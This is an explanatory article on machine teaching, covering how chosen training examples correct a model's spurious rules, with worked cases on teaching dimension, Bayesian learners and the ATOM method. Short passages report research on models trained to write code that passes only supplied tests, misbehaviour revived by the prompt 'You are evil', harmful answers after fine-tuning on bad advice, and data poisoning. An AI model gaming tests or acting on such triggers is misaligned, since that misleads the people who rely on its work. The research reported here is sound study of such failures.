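# Choosing training examples to correct the unintended rules a model has learned

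## What is an unintended rule, and how can added examples correct it?

In supervised learning, a program receives examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and adjusts its internal numbers until its own answers match. The trainer also wants the program to answer correctly on inputs that weren't in the examples. The intended rule is the mapping the trainer has in mind from every possible input to an output. An unintended rule is a different mapping that also fits the training data but gives different answers on other inputs. Researchers who study teaching call it a misconception.

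A model can score perfectly on its training data whether it has learned the intended rule or an unintended one. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) notes that image classifiers sometimes answer "ox" for a photograph of a green pasture with no ox in it, because oxen often stand on grass in the training photographs. A trainer can respond with corrective data, which means training examples added, removed, reweighted or rewritten to change the learned rule. Adding examples is the simplest case, and a small constructed problem can show why one picture can correct the rule when a thousand others cannot.

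### Four rules that fit the same pictures

Suppose every picture has two yes/no features: whether it contains an animal and whether it contains grass. The trainer wants the answer "yes" exactly when there is an animal. The training pictures are all either cows in meadows (answer: yes) or empty car parks (answer: no).

| Picture | Answer in the training data | Rule "animal" | Rule "grass" | Rule "animal and grass" | Rule "animal or grass" |
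|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and grass | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no | no | no | no |
| Animal, no grass | none | yes | no | no | yes |
| Grass, no animal | none | no | yes | no | yes |

Two features make four kinds of picture, and a rule answers yes or no for each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. These sixteen are the hypothesis space, the set of all rules that the learner could end up with. The training data fix two of the four answers, so 2² = 4 rules still fit. Adding a thousand more pictures of meadows with cows and car parks without cows would leave the same four rules, because they all give the same answers for those pictures, as the top two rows show.

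Testing on held-out data, the usual guard against bad generalisation, does not help here because the held-out pictures are of the same two kinds. Lee, Yao and Finn make the general point in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) that more data from the same source cannot distinguish between predictors whose average loss (a measure of error) on that source is at most some small number ε. In their example, which is close to the one in the table, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background are both perfect. Adding one correctly labelled picture of a cow in the desert separates them.

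Such a picture is a critical example, meaning an input on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers, shown with the right answer. The critical examples in the table are the two mixed kinds. A cow on a bare road, labeled "yes", rules out "grass" and "animal and grass". An empty meadow, labeled "no", rules out "grass" and "animal or grass". Together they leave only "animal", which completes what the theory of teaching calls a teaching set.

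Which picture is critical depends on the mistake. If the learner's rule is "animal and grass", the learner already answers no for an empty meadow, so adding a hundred correctly labeled pictures of empty meadows has no effect. Only the picture of the cow on the road will help, because the learner wrongly answers no for it.

The number of rules that fit the training set grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes/no features make 1,024 kinds of picture. If a training set covers 1,000 of them, the other 24 could each be labeled either way, so 2²⁴ rules, or almost 17 million, still fit.

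### Why a learner ends up with one rule and not another

A learner normally settles on one of the surviving rules, and its tendency to favour some rules over others that fit equally well is called its inductive bias. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), traces this bias to design choices such as the network's architecture, the procedure that adjusts it and the order in which it meets the data. Chance also affects which rule the learner settles on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of the same network that both do well in training but differ in later tests; which of them a training run reaches depends partly on the random numbers it starts from.

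In the picture example, a very small learner could compute a score u·a + v·g + b and convert it into a probability p of answering yes. Here a is 1 if there is an animal and 0 if not, g does the same for grass, and the learner has to find u, v and b. It can represent all four rules in the table. For example, u = 10, v = 0, b = −5 gives "animal", and u = 10, v = 10, b = −15 gives "animal and grass".

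It finds its numbers by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural networks. The loss is a single number that measures how far the answers are from the right ones, and each step moves every adjustable number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With the standard loss for yes/no questions, one picture with right answer y (1 for yes, 0 for no) produces these changes:

- change in u = step size × (y − p) × a
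- change in v = step size × (y − p) × g

In every training picture, a equals g, so each training step changes u and v by the same amount. If a learner starts with more weight on grass (v) than on animals (u), the difference stays the same however long training continues. A picture of a cow on a bare road (a = 1, g = 0) raises u without changing v, and a picture of an empty meadow (a = 0, g = 1) lowers v without changing u. Both also change b. Mixed pictures like these correct the rule because only they change u and v by different amounts.

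A real image network receives pixels instead of two tidy features, and its training takes millions of such steps, which adjust up to billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can calculate the effect of one picture from a formula of this kind. Much corrective work also begins only at fine-tuning, when an already trained network is trained further on a smaller dataset. The network therefore already has an established rule when it receives the new examples.

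Models often settle on the wrong rule, and the usual explanation is that the wrong rule is simpler. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), training tends to find whichever pattern is easier to learn, though networks sometimes learn the unwanted pattern even when it is no easier. Large networks can also memorise the few training examples that contradict the easy pattern and keep using that pattern for everything else.

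Training data can contain evidence against an unintended rule without preventing a model from learning it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid game where apples earn a point, monsters cost a point, and shields protect against monsters but earn nothing. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, and the agent learned to collect shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept favouring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. The short episodes did contain evidence against this rule, since the agent ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield, but preferring shields still scored well enough. A second agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, encountered many situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

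### What makes a cue spurious

Grass in the example is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Statistics alone cannot identify grass as the spurious cue here. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a correlation between an answer and an attribute as spurious if the answer's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability. If the two kinds of training picture are equally common, the probability of "yes" is 1 given grass and 1/2 overall, so grass meets this condition. The presence of an animal also meets it, with the same probabilities.

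The trainer's purpose determines whether a rule is intended or unintended. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) makes this argument about Waterbirds, a standard test set in which researchers pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. They assumed that the background is irrelevant to the kind of bird. Someone who wanted to classify habitats would consider the bird spurious instead.

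The remedy also depends on where the cue comes from. Real waterbirds spend their time near water, so that correlation will persist in any representative sample of photographs. If one photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the correlation is an accident of how the pictures were collected, and broader sampling should weaken it. A network also may not use every cue present in the data, so *UNMASK* separates the search for suspicious cues from the test of whether a classifier relies on them.

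### What a trainer can change

Most training minimises a sum of the form Σ wᵢ · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss measures the mismatch between the network's answer f(xᵢ) on example i and the given answer yᵢ, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that example counts. Data interventions change the examples or their weights.

- Adding puts in new pairs, such as the cow on the road. Trainers can photograph them, write them, or manufacture them by cutting out the animal and pasting it onto another background.
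- Removing takes out pairs that support the unintended rule.
- Reweighting raises or lowers wᵢ. Doubling a weight has the same effect on the total as including the example twice.
- Rewriting alters an existing pair. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people edited film reviews so that the opposite verdict became the right one. To turn negative reviews positive they most often took out words like "bad" and "worst" and put in words like "great" and "good".
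- Changing the prompt leaves the answer as it is and alters the request around it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) the researchers had training data with an unwanted behaviour in it, such as code that passes only the supplied test, and inserted an instruction that asks for precisely that behaviour. They expected the model to learn to do it on request and not otherwise. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a variant that gives this instruction only to the examples with the unwanted trait and a range of other prompts to the clean ones.

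Removing or reweighting examples helps only if the training set already contains some that break the unintended rule. If every picture shows either a cow in a meadow or an empty car park, the trainer has to add a mixed picture, such as a cow in a car park, or make one by rewriting an existing picture, for instance by painting out the grass. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background, so a trainer can give those more weight.

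Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting bad training examples with correcting them. A language model fine-tuned on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 28.5% of the time. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice before training lowered the rate to 26.8%, a drop too small to distinguish from zero with three training runs. Replacing the same quarter with correct advice lowered it to 19.5%.

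Two other kinds of remedy leave the data unchanged. One changes the loss function, for example by adding a penalty when an image classifier relies on the background. The other changes the network's weights directly, for example by deleting the units that respond to the unwanted cue. Reweighting is a borderline case. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* groups it with changes to the model because the dataset itself stays the same.

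One argument for editing a model's rules directly is that a correction taught through examples may not extend beyond them. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) gives the example of a classifier fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels, which is not guaranteed to recognise a scooter or a truck with wooden wheels. The trainer has to test how far the correction extends.

### Teaching and active learning

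Either a teacher or the learner can choose the critical examples. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows the target rule computes which examples will lead the learner to it. In active learning, the learner selects inputs and receives their answers.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares random examples, active learning and teaching on a problem with one unknown. Numbers between 0 and 1 are labelled yes if they are at or above a threshold and no if they are below it, and the learner must locate the threshold to within 0.001. With random examples, it needs on the order of a thousand, since n random numbers lie about 1/n apart. An active learner needs about ten questions, because it asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval and each answer halves that interval. A teacher gives two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above.

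The comparison favors the teacher, who already knew the threshold. Zhu and colleagues reply that knowing a rule is different from being able to transmit it, since a geologist who can classify rocks on sight still has to teach students by showing them rocks. The trainer with the animal pictures likewise knows the rule but has to teach it through examples.

Active learning requires less human work, because a person only has to label the selected examples, and it can find critical examples even when nobody has identified the spurious cue. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested image networks by adding labels for the pictures on which they were least confident. On Waterbirds, a disproportionate share of these pictures showed birds on the wrong background. Networks trained this way matched the final accuracy of random selection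 with a fifth of the labels, and were 11 percentage points more accurate with the same number of labels. Only networks already trained on a large general image collection benefited. Those that started from random weights gained nothing over random selection, and some did worse.

The method can also miss mistakes that the learner makes confidently, because it selects examples the learner is unsure about. A learner that is fully confident in the rule "grass" will answer yes for a picture of an empty meadow, so the method will never select that picture. A teacher who knows that the answer is no, and who suspects the rule "grass", would show that picture first. Lee and colleagues partly get around this problem by training several predictors that fit the same data but disagree elsewhere, then requesting answers where they disagree most. In their experiments, a single answer was sometimes enough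 to pick the right predictor.

### Finding, choosing, checking

Correcting an unintended rule therefore involves three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The first is to find out what rule the learner holds. In the table, that means picking one column out of four, but no such table exists for a language model, and the symptoms can be odd. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that rejected the sum 5 + 8 = 13 as incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

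The trainer then has to choose examples for which the suspected rule and the intended rule produce different outputs. If the suspicion is wrong, these examples may have no effect, like the hundred empty meadows.

Finally, the trainer has to check the result on inputs where the two rules disagree, preferably of kinds that were not among the corrections, since the network may have memorised those. The check should also look for side effects, meaning changes in behaviour that the new data was not meant to teach. Good behaviour under ordinary conditions is weak evidence that the correction worked. A second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models trained on insecure code under a prompt describing a malicious assistant. With no special instructions, the models almost never showed the broader misbehaviour that such code usually induces, but the instruction "You are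 evil" easily brought it back.

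## If every possible rule is known, which examples should a teacher choose?

A teacher can compute the best examples exactly, given a complete list of the rules the learner could hold and a description of how the learner reacts to an example. The simplest learner in the theory keeps every rule that agrees with all the examples so far and discards the rest. The remaining rules are called its version space. In the picture problem, the original training pictures cut the version space from 16 rules to four.

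A teaching set for a rule is a set of correctly answered examples that is consistent with only that rule. The cow on the bare road and the empty meadow form a teaching set for "animal". Both are needed, because each alone is also consistent with one other rule.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turn this into a measure of how hard a whole hypothesis space H is to teach. They find the smallest teaching set for each rule and take the largest of those sizes, which they call the teaching dimension:

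TD(H) = max over rules h in H of (size of the smallest teaching set for h)

Each of the four surviving rules needs two pictures, so the teaching dimension is 2. If "animal or grass" were not a possible rule for the learner, "animal" and "grass" would need only one picture each. A picture of an animal without grass would be a yes only under "animal", and a picture of grass without an animal would be a yes only under "grass". "Animal and grass" would still need both pictures, because each would rule out only one of the other two rules, so the teaching dimension would still be 2.

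Goldman and Kearns give an extreme example of this last case, with n inputs, one rule that answers no to all of them, and n other rules that each answer yes to exactly one input. Each of those n rules can be taught with one example, but the rule that always answers no takes n, because each example rules out only one rival. Removing that rule lowers the teaching dimension from n to 1. In corrective data, a rival that differs from the intended rule on only one input, where no other rival differs, needs its own example.

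The definition requires a teaching set to work on every learner that stays consistent with its examples. Otherwise, the teacher and the learner could agree on a code. Zhu and colleagues describe a code in which showing the i-th input means the i-th rule, whatever the input's label, so one example would be enough to teach a rule from any list.

### What narrower hypothesis spaces save

If a learner with ten yes/no features could hold any rule, the teacher would have to show all 1,024 kinds of picture. The teacher needs far fewer examples if the learner considers only rules that require certain features to be present, such as "animal and grass and sky". Goldman and Kearns prove that teaching a rule of this type takes r + 1 examples if it requires r of the n features, or n examples if it requires all of them.

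The teacher first shows a picture with only the required features and answers yes. That eliminates every rule that requires anything more. The teacher then removes the required features one at a time and answers no each time, which proves that each is necessary. For the rule "animal", the teacher needs two pictures out of 1,024.

People choose examples like these without knowing the theory. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked 39 people to teach rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". The strings they gave as breaking the rule tended to be near misses, and many were light edits of a string that followed it, such as 1234A after 12345. Other people could often guess the rule from a handful of these examples, though success varied with the rule and the teacher.

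The saving can also grow with the precision the trainer wants. In the threshold problem of Zhu and colleagues, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, or about log₂(1/ε) questions from an active learner. A teacher needs only two examples, however small ε is. Reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 multiplies the number of random examples by about a thousand and doubles the active learner's questions from about 10 to about 20.

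### Finding the smallest teaching set

With four rules, the teacher can find the smallest teaching set by inspection. Goldman and Kearns show that the general task is the same as minimum set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every object. Here the objects are the rival rules, and each possible example corresponds to the set of rivals it would rule out. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the running time growing impractically fast as the problem gets larger.

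The usual substitute is the greedy algorithm. At each step it picks the example that rules out the most surviving rivals, and it stops when none survive. It doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose there are six rivals and three possible examples:

- Example A rules out rivals 1, 2 and 3.
- Example B rules out rivals 4, 5 and 6.
- Example C rules out rivals 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The greedy algorithm starts with C, which removes four rivals, and then needs both A and B to remove rivals 3 and 6, even though A and B alone would have been enough.

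A greedy teacher, who always picks the example that rules out the most remaining rival rules, needs at most about ln m times as many examples as the best teacher, where m is the initial number of rivals. For a million rivals, that is a factor of about 14. To see why, suppose the smallest teaching set has k examples. Together they rule out every rival, so at each step at least one of them rules out at least 1/k of the rivals that remain, and the greedy choice rules out at least as many. After t steps, at most m(1 − 1/k)ᵗ rivals remain, which is below 1 once t reaches k · ln m.

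The teacher therefore needs a manageable number of examples, but choosing them may take too much computation, because the algorithm has to compare candidate examples against every surviving rival. If any rule over ten features is allowed, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. Goldman and Kearns point out that interesting rules usually have short descriptions and that nobody would write them out as lists of answers. They leave open how hard the covering problem is for such rules in general. For some families, such as rules that require certain features, the teacher can construct the examples directly, without a search.

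### Teaching a learner that minimises a loss

Most practical learners don't keep a list of surviving rules. They adjust numbers until some loss is as low as possible. Zhu and colleagues write the teaching of such a learner as one optimisation problem inside another:

- Teacher: choose the dataset D that minimises ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η · |D|
- Learner: θ̂ is the θ that minimises Σ loss(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖², with the sum running over the examples (x, y) in D

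In the learner's problem, θ stands for all the learner's adjustable numbers, and the loss measures its error on one example. The term λ‖θ‖² is a penalty of strength λ that favours small numbers, a common way to build in an inductive bias. Training on D gives θ̂. In the teacher's problem, θ* is the target, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is the squared distance between θ̂ and the target, |D| is the number of examples, and η is the penalty for each example. The teacher controls only D, and must work out the θ̂ that the learner would reach from each D it considers.

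A more general version replaces the distance with any measure of how dissatisfied the teacher is, and the count of examples with any measure of teaching effort. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the learner's step returns the version space, the dissatisfaction is zero if only the target survives and infinite otherwise, and the effort is the number of examples. An attacker who tampers with training data to plant a harmful rule faces the same mathematical problem, with that rule as θ*.

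The right example can depend on how the learner fits its data. Zhu and colleagues consider teaching a line through the origin, y = θx, with a single point. Suppose the target slope is 1. A learner without a penalty on large slopes learns it from the point (1, 1). A learner with a penalty of strength λ arrives at the slope xy/(x² + λ), so for λ = 1 the same point gives a slope of 1/2. To teach this learner a slope of 1, the teacher has to show a point that isn't on the target line, such as (1, 2). If the teacher assumes λ = 1 but it is actually 2, that point gives a slope of 2/3.

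The best single example here therefore has a wrong answer. Corrective data normally has to be correct, and a teacher who keeps to that restriction can get close by using more examples. When λ = 1, 99 copies of (1, 1) produce a slope of 0.99, so the teacher uses 98 extra examples and is still left with a small error.

A teacher who knows the learner's habits can sometimes improve its result by removing correct data. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a threshold learner that places its cut-off midway between the two closest examples with opposite answers. If it trains on all n random examples, its error shrinks like 1/n. If the teacher gives it only the pair that lies most symmetrically around the true cut-off, the error shrinks like 1/n², because with about n²/4 pairs to choose from, one is likely to have its midpoint very near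 the true cut-off. But the two numbers in that pair may be far apart, which would leave a learner that kept every consistent cut-off much less certain than if it had seen all the data.

### Learners that weigh the rules

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each rule. It starts from a student prior, the weight p(h) that it gives each rule h before teaching. After seeing data D, its weight on h is

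p(h | D) = p(D | h) · p(h) / Σ p(D | h′) · p(h′)

where the sum runs over all rules h′ and p(D | h) is the probability of seeing D if h is the true rule. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, has the teacher minimise

−log p(h* | D) + effort(D)

where h* is the target. The first term is zero if the learner is certain of the target and rises as the target's weight falls. The effort can be as simple as a fixed cost c per example. The teaching dimension fits in here too: Zhu recovers it by giving all rules equal weight and making c small enough.

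The prior matters when the teacher cannot show a full teaching set. Suppose the learner with four surviving rules gives "grass" a probability of 60%, "animal and grass" 25%, "animal" 10% and "animal or grass" 5%. The cow on the road removes "grass" and "animal and grass", which raises the probability of "animal" to 10/15, or 67%. The empty meadow removes "grass" and "animal or grass", which raises it only to 10/35, or 29%, so the cow is the better choice if the teacher can show just one picture.

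Zhu's objective also determines how many pictures are worth showing. With natural logarithms, the teacher should show both pictures if c is below 0.41, only the cow if c is between 0.41 and 1.90, and neither if c is above 1.90. Zhu also finds that if a learner estimating an average has a narrow enough prior, examples would change its estimate too little to be worth showing.

When a learner has a strong prior, the best training data can be unrepresentative. In another of Zhu's examples, the learner has to learn how often three kinds of item occur, and the true shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. Its prior works like ten imaginary observations, split 6, 3 and 1. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, the best set Zhu's algorithm finds has ten items, split 0, 2 and 8. That set scores 2.65 on Zhu's objective, where lower is better, while a split of 1, 3 and 6, which matches the true shares exactly, scores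 4.51. The learner adds the new items to its imaginary ones, so the matching split would leave it with average estimates of 35%, 30% and 35%. The lopsided split brings them to 30%, 25% and 45%, which is closer to the true shares.

If there is no penalty for using more examples, the teacher can provide enough of them to outweigh the learner's prior. Zhu's algorithm was still adding examples when it reached its computing limit at a little over 3,000, and by then their proportions almost exactly matched the true ones. In this model, whether a trainer should skew the corrective data or just provide a lot of it depends on the size of the penalty for additional examples.

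All this relies on the teacher having the prior right. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) propose a teacher that hedges by choosing D with probability proportional to p(h* | D) raised to a power α. A very large α means always showing the best data, and α = 0 means picking at random among data that fit the target. With α = 1, the value they use, a teacher choosing between the two mixed pictures for the learner above would show the cow on the road 70% of the time and the empty meadow 30%. This is worse on average than always showing the cow on the road if the assumed prior is correct, but safer if the learner's real mistake is "animal or grass", which the cow on the road would never correct.

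### Learners that expect to be taught

Shafto and colleagues also describe a learner who knows that a helpful teacher picked the examples. This learner replaces p(D | h) with the probability that a teacher with h in mind would choose D. The teacher's choice depends on what the learner will infer, so each is defined in terms of the other. One way to solve for both is to start from randomly chosen examples and repeatedly update the learner's inferences and the teacher's choices from each other until neither changes.

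Suppose the rule to be taught is a rectangle on a grid. If the learner only eliminates inconsistent rules, Goldman and Kearns's method uses six examples: two opposite corners, labelled yes, and four points just outside the rectangle, one beyond each side, labelled no. A learner that expects help can identify the rectangle from the two corners alone, because it infers that a teacher with a larger rectangle in mind would have put the points further apart.

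People seem to reason this way. In an experiment with 73 students, those acting as teachers strongly favoured the corners for their yes examples. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, and students who had picked the points themselves did not.

Ordinary training procedures get none of this benefit. As Zhu and colleagues note, the learner in most teaching problems treats its examples as random draws, so the examples alone have to exclude every rival rule. For their string rules, Ouyang and Frank built a machine learner that assumes its examples were chosen to help. On the same human-made examples, its accuracy was at best 80%, compared with 25% for a learner that treated them as random. But it had to choose among only three candidate rules per task, because the full calculation took too much computation.

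### When it helps to watch the learner

The teachers so far prepare all their examples in advance, whereas a human tutor would look at the student's answers and adjust. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) work out when adjusting helps. Their learner holds one rule at a time. After each example, it moves to the rule in its version space with the lowest value of a preference function σ(h′; h), where h is the current rule and h′ is a possible next one. If several rules tie, it may pick any of them. They measure success by the number of examples the teacher needs, in the worst case, before the learner's current rule is the target.

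If the learner's preferences among rules don't depend on its current rule, watching the learner doesn't help the teacher. A learner with no preferences may keep choosing wrong rules as long as any fit the examples, so the teacher needs a full teaching set whatever the learner answers. If the learner has a fixed ranking of rules, the teacher has to eliminate every wrong rule ranked equal to or above the target, and those rules don't change during teaching.

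Chen and colleagues show that watching the learner can help only if its preferences among rules are local, meaning they depend on its current rule, and include ties. Without ties, a teacher who knows the learner's starting rule could predict every change of rule and choose all the examples in advance.

A simplified case shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the learner wrongly answers yes on a strip of 15 cells. Whenever the teacher marks one of these cells "no", the learner keeps the cells on one side of it, with no preference for either side, and gives up the rest. A teacher who can watch the learner marks the middle cell, sees which seven cells the learner has kept, marks the middle of those, and so on, finishing after four examples. A teacher who can't watch has to mark all 15, because any unmarked cell could be in the part the learner keeps.

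Chen and colleagues study learners whose rules consist of one or two rectangles on a grid. The learner prefers small changes and is reluctant to switch between one rectangle and two. They prove that if its initial rectangles cover s cells, the best teacher who cannot watch the learner may need more examples than the best teacher who can, by a factor that grows at least as fast as s/log s.

The large gain appears only when the learner starts with two rectangles and the target is one. In simulations on a 15 × 15 grid, teachers who couldn't watch the learner did well in the other three combinations. Similarly, in a study of 200 people on a smaller grid, the adaptive teacher beat the greedy one by a wide margin when people had to drop an extra rectangle, but the two performed nearly equally well when the target had two rectangles.

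Removing a surplus piece is close to what a trainer must do with a rule like "animal or grass", which leads the learner to answer yes correctly for animals but wrongly for grass. People often keep such pieces. In a separate study with 215 participants, some had to start with two rectangles and then saw the evidence change so that one was enough. They still kept two in 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly due to the interface, which let people drag the edges of their old rectangles instead of starting again.

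### What the teacher has to know

Classical machine teaching assumes that the teacher knows the target, the learner and the hypothesis space, and Zhu describes such a teacher as "almost omnipotent". The assumption of a known target is the easiest to relax. A trainer who can give the right answer for any input, but can't express the intended rule as a set of numbers θ*, can judge the learner by its errors on a test set instead of its distance from θ*.

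The second assumption can fail partly or completely. If the teacher in the straight-line example doesn't know λ, no finite dataset will teach the slope exactly, but the teacher can ask the learner for a prediction and use the answer to estimate λ. The same method works for a learner whose prior is unknown, as the next section explains. If the teacher knows nothing about the learner, it can only train the learner on one dataset after another and compare the results. If the learner follows gradients, the teacher can use partial knowledge of its training steps, which a later section covers.

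A mistake about the hypothesis space is harder to notice. Suppose the teacher believes that "animal" and "grass" are the only rules the learner could hold. Then one picture of a cow on a bare road is a complete teaching set. But a learner that can also hold "animal or grass" will answer that picture correctly and still answer yes for an empty meadow.

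## How can a teacher infer which wrong rule a student holds?

A teacher often knows the common mistakes in a subject but not which of them a particular student makes. Some children who have learned to add fractions apply the same method to multiplication. They keep the shared denominator, so they answer 2/5 for 1/5 × 2/5. Others apply the multiplication method to addition. They add the numerators and add the denominators, so they answer 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. A multiplication example that corrects the first mistake does little to correct the second, so the teacher has to work out from the student's answers which mistake the student is making.

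Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, propose a method for inferring a student's wrong rule called ATOM (Adaptive Teaching tOward Misconceptions). They also built ADAPT, a set of tests that compares ATOM with other teachers, including GPT-4. A teacher who knows the student's prior beliefs can pick the example that most raises the student's belief in the target rule, but ATOM has to estimate those prior beliefs first.

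### Question, guess, answer

In each round, the teacher poses an input x, the student guesses an output ŷ, and the teacher reveals the correct output y. The teacher learns something about the student from the guess, and the student can then use x and y as a training example.

ATOM assumes that each student belongs to one of a few types. Each type, written α, has its own student prior p(h | α) over the rules h, which the student updates by Bayes' rule as answers come in. Before choosing each new example, ATOM makes two calculations:

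- Diagnosis: α̂ is the α that maximises Σ log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ, Dᵢ, α), summed over the guesses so far
- Choice: the next example is the (x, y) that maximises p(h* | D, (x, y), α̂)

Here Dᵢ is the set of examples the student saw before question i, D is the set of all examples so far, and h* is the target rule. ATOM picks the type under which the student's guesses are most probable. Because Dᵢ grows with each round, ATOM compares the fifth guess with what a student of each type would believe after four corrections. It then chooses the next example as if the best-fitting type were certain.

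### A worked case with fractions

ADAPT's fraction task has three possible rules for multiplication and three for addition, which makes nine combinations. The multiplication rules give these answers:

| Rule for multiplication | 1/2 × 1/6 | 1/5 × 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply numerators and denominators (correct) | 1/12 | 2/25 |
| Make the denominators equal, then multiply only the numerators | 3/6 | 2/5 |
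| Multiply only the numerators if the denominators are equal, otherwise multiply both | 1/12 | 2/5 |

The two wrong rules for addition are to add numerators and denominators always, or to do so only when the denominators differ.

Suppose an "addition generaliser", who over-applies the method for addition, gives the correct addition rule a weight of 90% and each wrong one 5%, but gives the correct multiplication rule 10% and each wrong one 45%. A "multiplication generaliser" has the same weights with the two operations swapped. If beliefs about the two operations are independent, both types start with a 9% belief in the correct pair of rules (10% × 90%).

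The teacher considers both types equally likely and asks the student for 1/2 × 1/6. The student answers 3/6. An addition generaliser gives this answer with probability 45% and a multiplication generaliser with probability 5%, so the probability that the student is an addition generaliser is now 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, and ATOM selects that type.

The teacher now reveals the answer, 1/12. That eliminates the rule that gave 3/6 but leaves the third rule in the table, which also gives 1/12. An addition generaliser's weight on the correct multiplication rule rises to 10/55, or 18%, and the belief in the complete target rises to 16%. The teacher can compare possible next examples by the belief that each would produce:

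| Next example | Addition generaliser | Multiplication generaliser |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/25 | 90% | 10% |
| 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | 18% | 95% |
| 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5 | 17% | 17% |
| 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | 16% | 9% |

ATOM picks 1/5 × 2/5 because the student's remaining wrong rule fails only when the denominators are equal. A teacher who had misdiagnosed the student would pick 1/2 + 1/3 instead, which would barely change the student's belief in the target.

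A correct first answer would have given the teacher less information. An addition generaliser answers 1/12 with probability 55% and a multiplication generaliser with probability 95%, so the teacher should assign a probability of 37% to the first type and 63% to the second. ATOM would then treat the student as a multiplication generaliser and be wrong more than a third of the time, at least until later guesses corrected it. Ross and Andreas mention an alternative that weights all student types by their probability instead of keeping only the most probable one.

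Real pupils also reach right answers by wrong rules. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) uses 20,964 pupils' responses to 15 multiple-choice mathematics questions, each with a short written explanation. In 1.6% of the responses, the answer was right but the explanation showed a misconception. A teacher who saw only the answers would have missed these misconceptions.

### Why 3 and 4 are the critical examples

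In ADAPT's second task, a mystery machine takes in a number x. Its output is undefined for some inputs and a·x + b for the rest. The student has to find a, b and the condition that makes the output undefined. With 11 possible values of a, 9 of b and 42 possible conditions (such as "even" or "greater than 7"), there are 4,158 possible rules.

Suppose the output is really undefined for inputs greater than 2, but the student believes "greater than 4".

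| Input | Machine's output | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | a number | a number |
| 3 or 4 | undefined | a number |
| 5 or more | undefined | undefined |

Only 3 and 4 can show the student that the condition is wrong. If the inputs are the whole numbers from −20 to 20, a teacher who picks at random without repeats will need 14 questions on average to reach one of them.

One session from the paper shows the effect of a weak choice. GPT-4 was teaching a simulated student with this mistake. It asked about 3, and the student wrongly predicted a number. It then asked about −1, −5 and −10, which the student got right, before asking about 4, which the student got wrong.

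A teacher would not need to diagnose a student who always drops a rule that an example contradicts, because four well-chosen examples would be enough. The outputs for 0 and 2 determine a and b. The output is defined at 2 but undefined at 3 and 4, which leaves "greater than 2" as the only possible condition. In the fraction task, the two examples 1/5 × 2/5 and 1/2 + 1/3 are enough.

Identifying a student's wrong rule is more useful when the student gives up rules slowly. ADAPT's simulated students allow for errors in the examples, so they give a contradicted rule less weight instead of discarding it. The teacher may have to give several examples that contradict the wrong rule, and each example that doesn't wastes a turn.

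### What ATOM and GPT-4 achieved

In the third task, students spell English past tenses, and each student is unfamiliar with one of four classes of verb, such as those that turn a final "y" into "ied". The task has no finite list of rules. Each simulated student is a statistical model with 10,528 adjustable numbers.

Lessons lasted 40 questions in the fraction and machine tasks, and 50 in the verb task. The main measure was the simulated student's belief in the target over the whole lesson, so faster teaching scored higher. ATOM came close to a similar teacher that was given the student's type, and it beat one that guessed the type at the start and never revised it. GPT-4 beat random examples but did worse than both ATOM and the teacher that never revised its guess.

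GPT-4 did worse than these teachers even when its instructions stated the student's type, so poor diagnosis was only part of its problem. When it had to infer the type, it chose very similar examples for the two types of student in the machine task. When the researchers asked it to name the type at the end of each lesson, it was right every time for verbs, 67% of the time for fractions and 53% of the time for the machine, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on the machine task fell from 64% after 10 questions to 53% after 40. Ross and Andreas suspect that it relied too much on recent answers, which in these tasks came from students who had already learned the rule.

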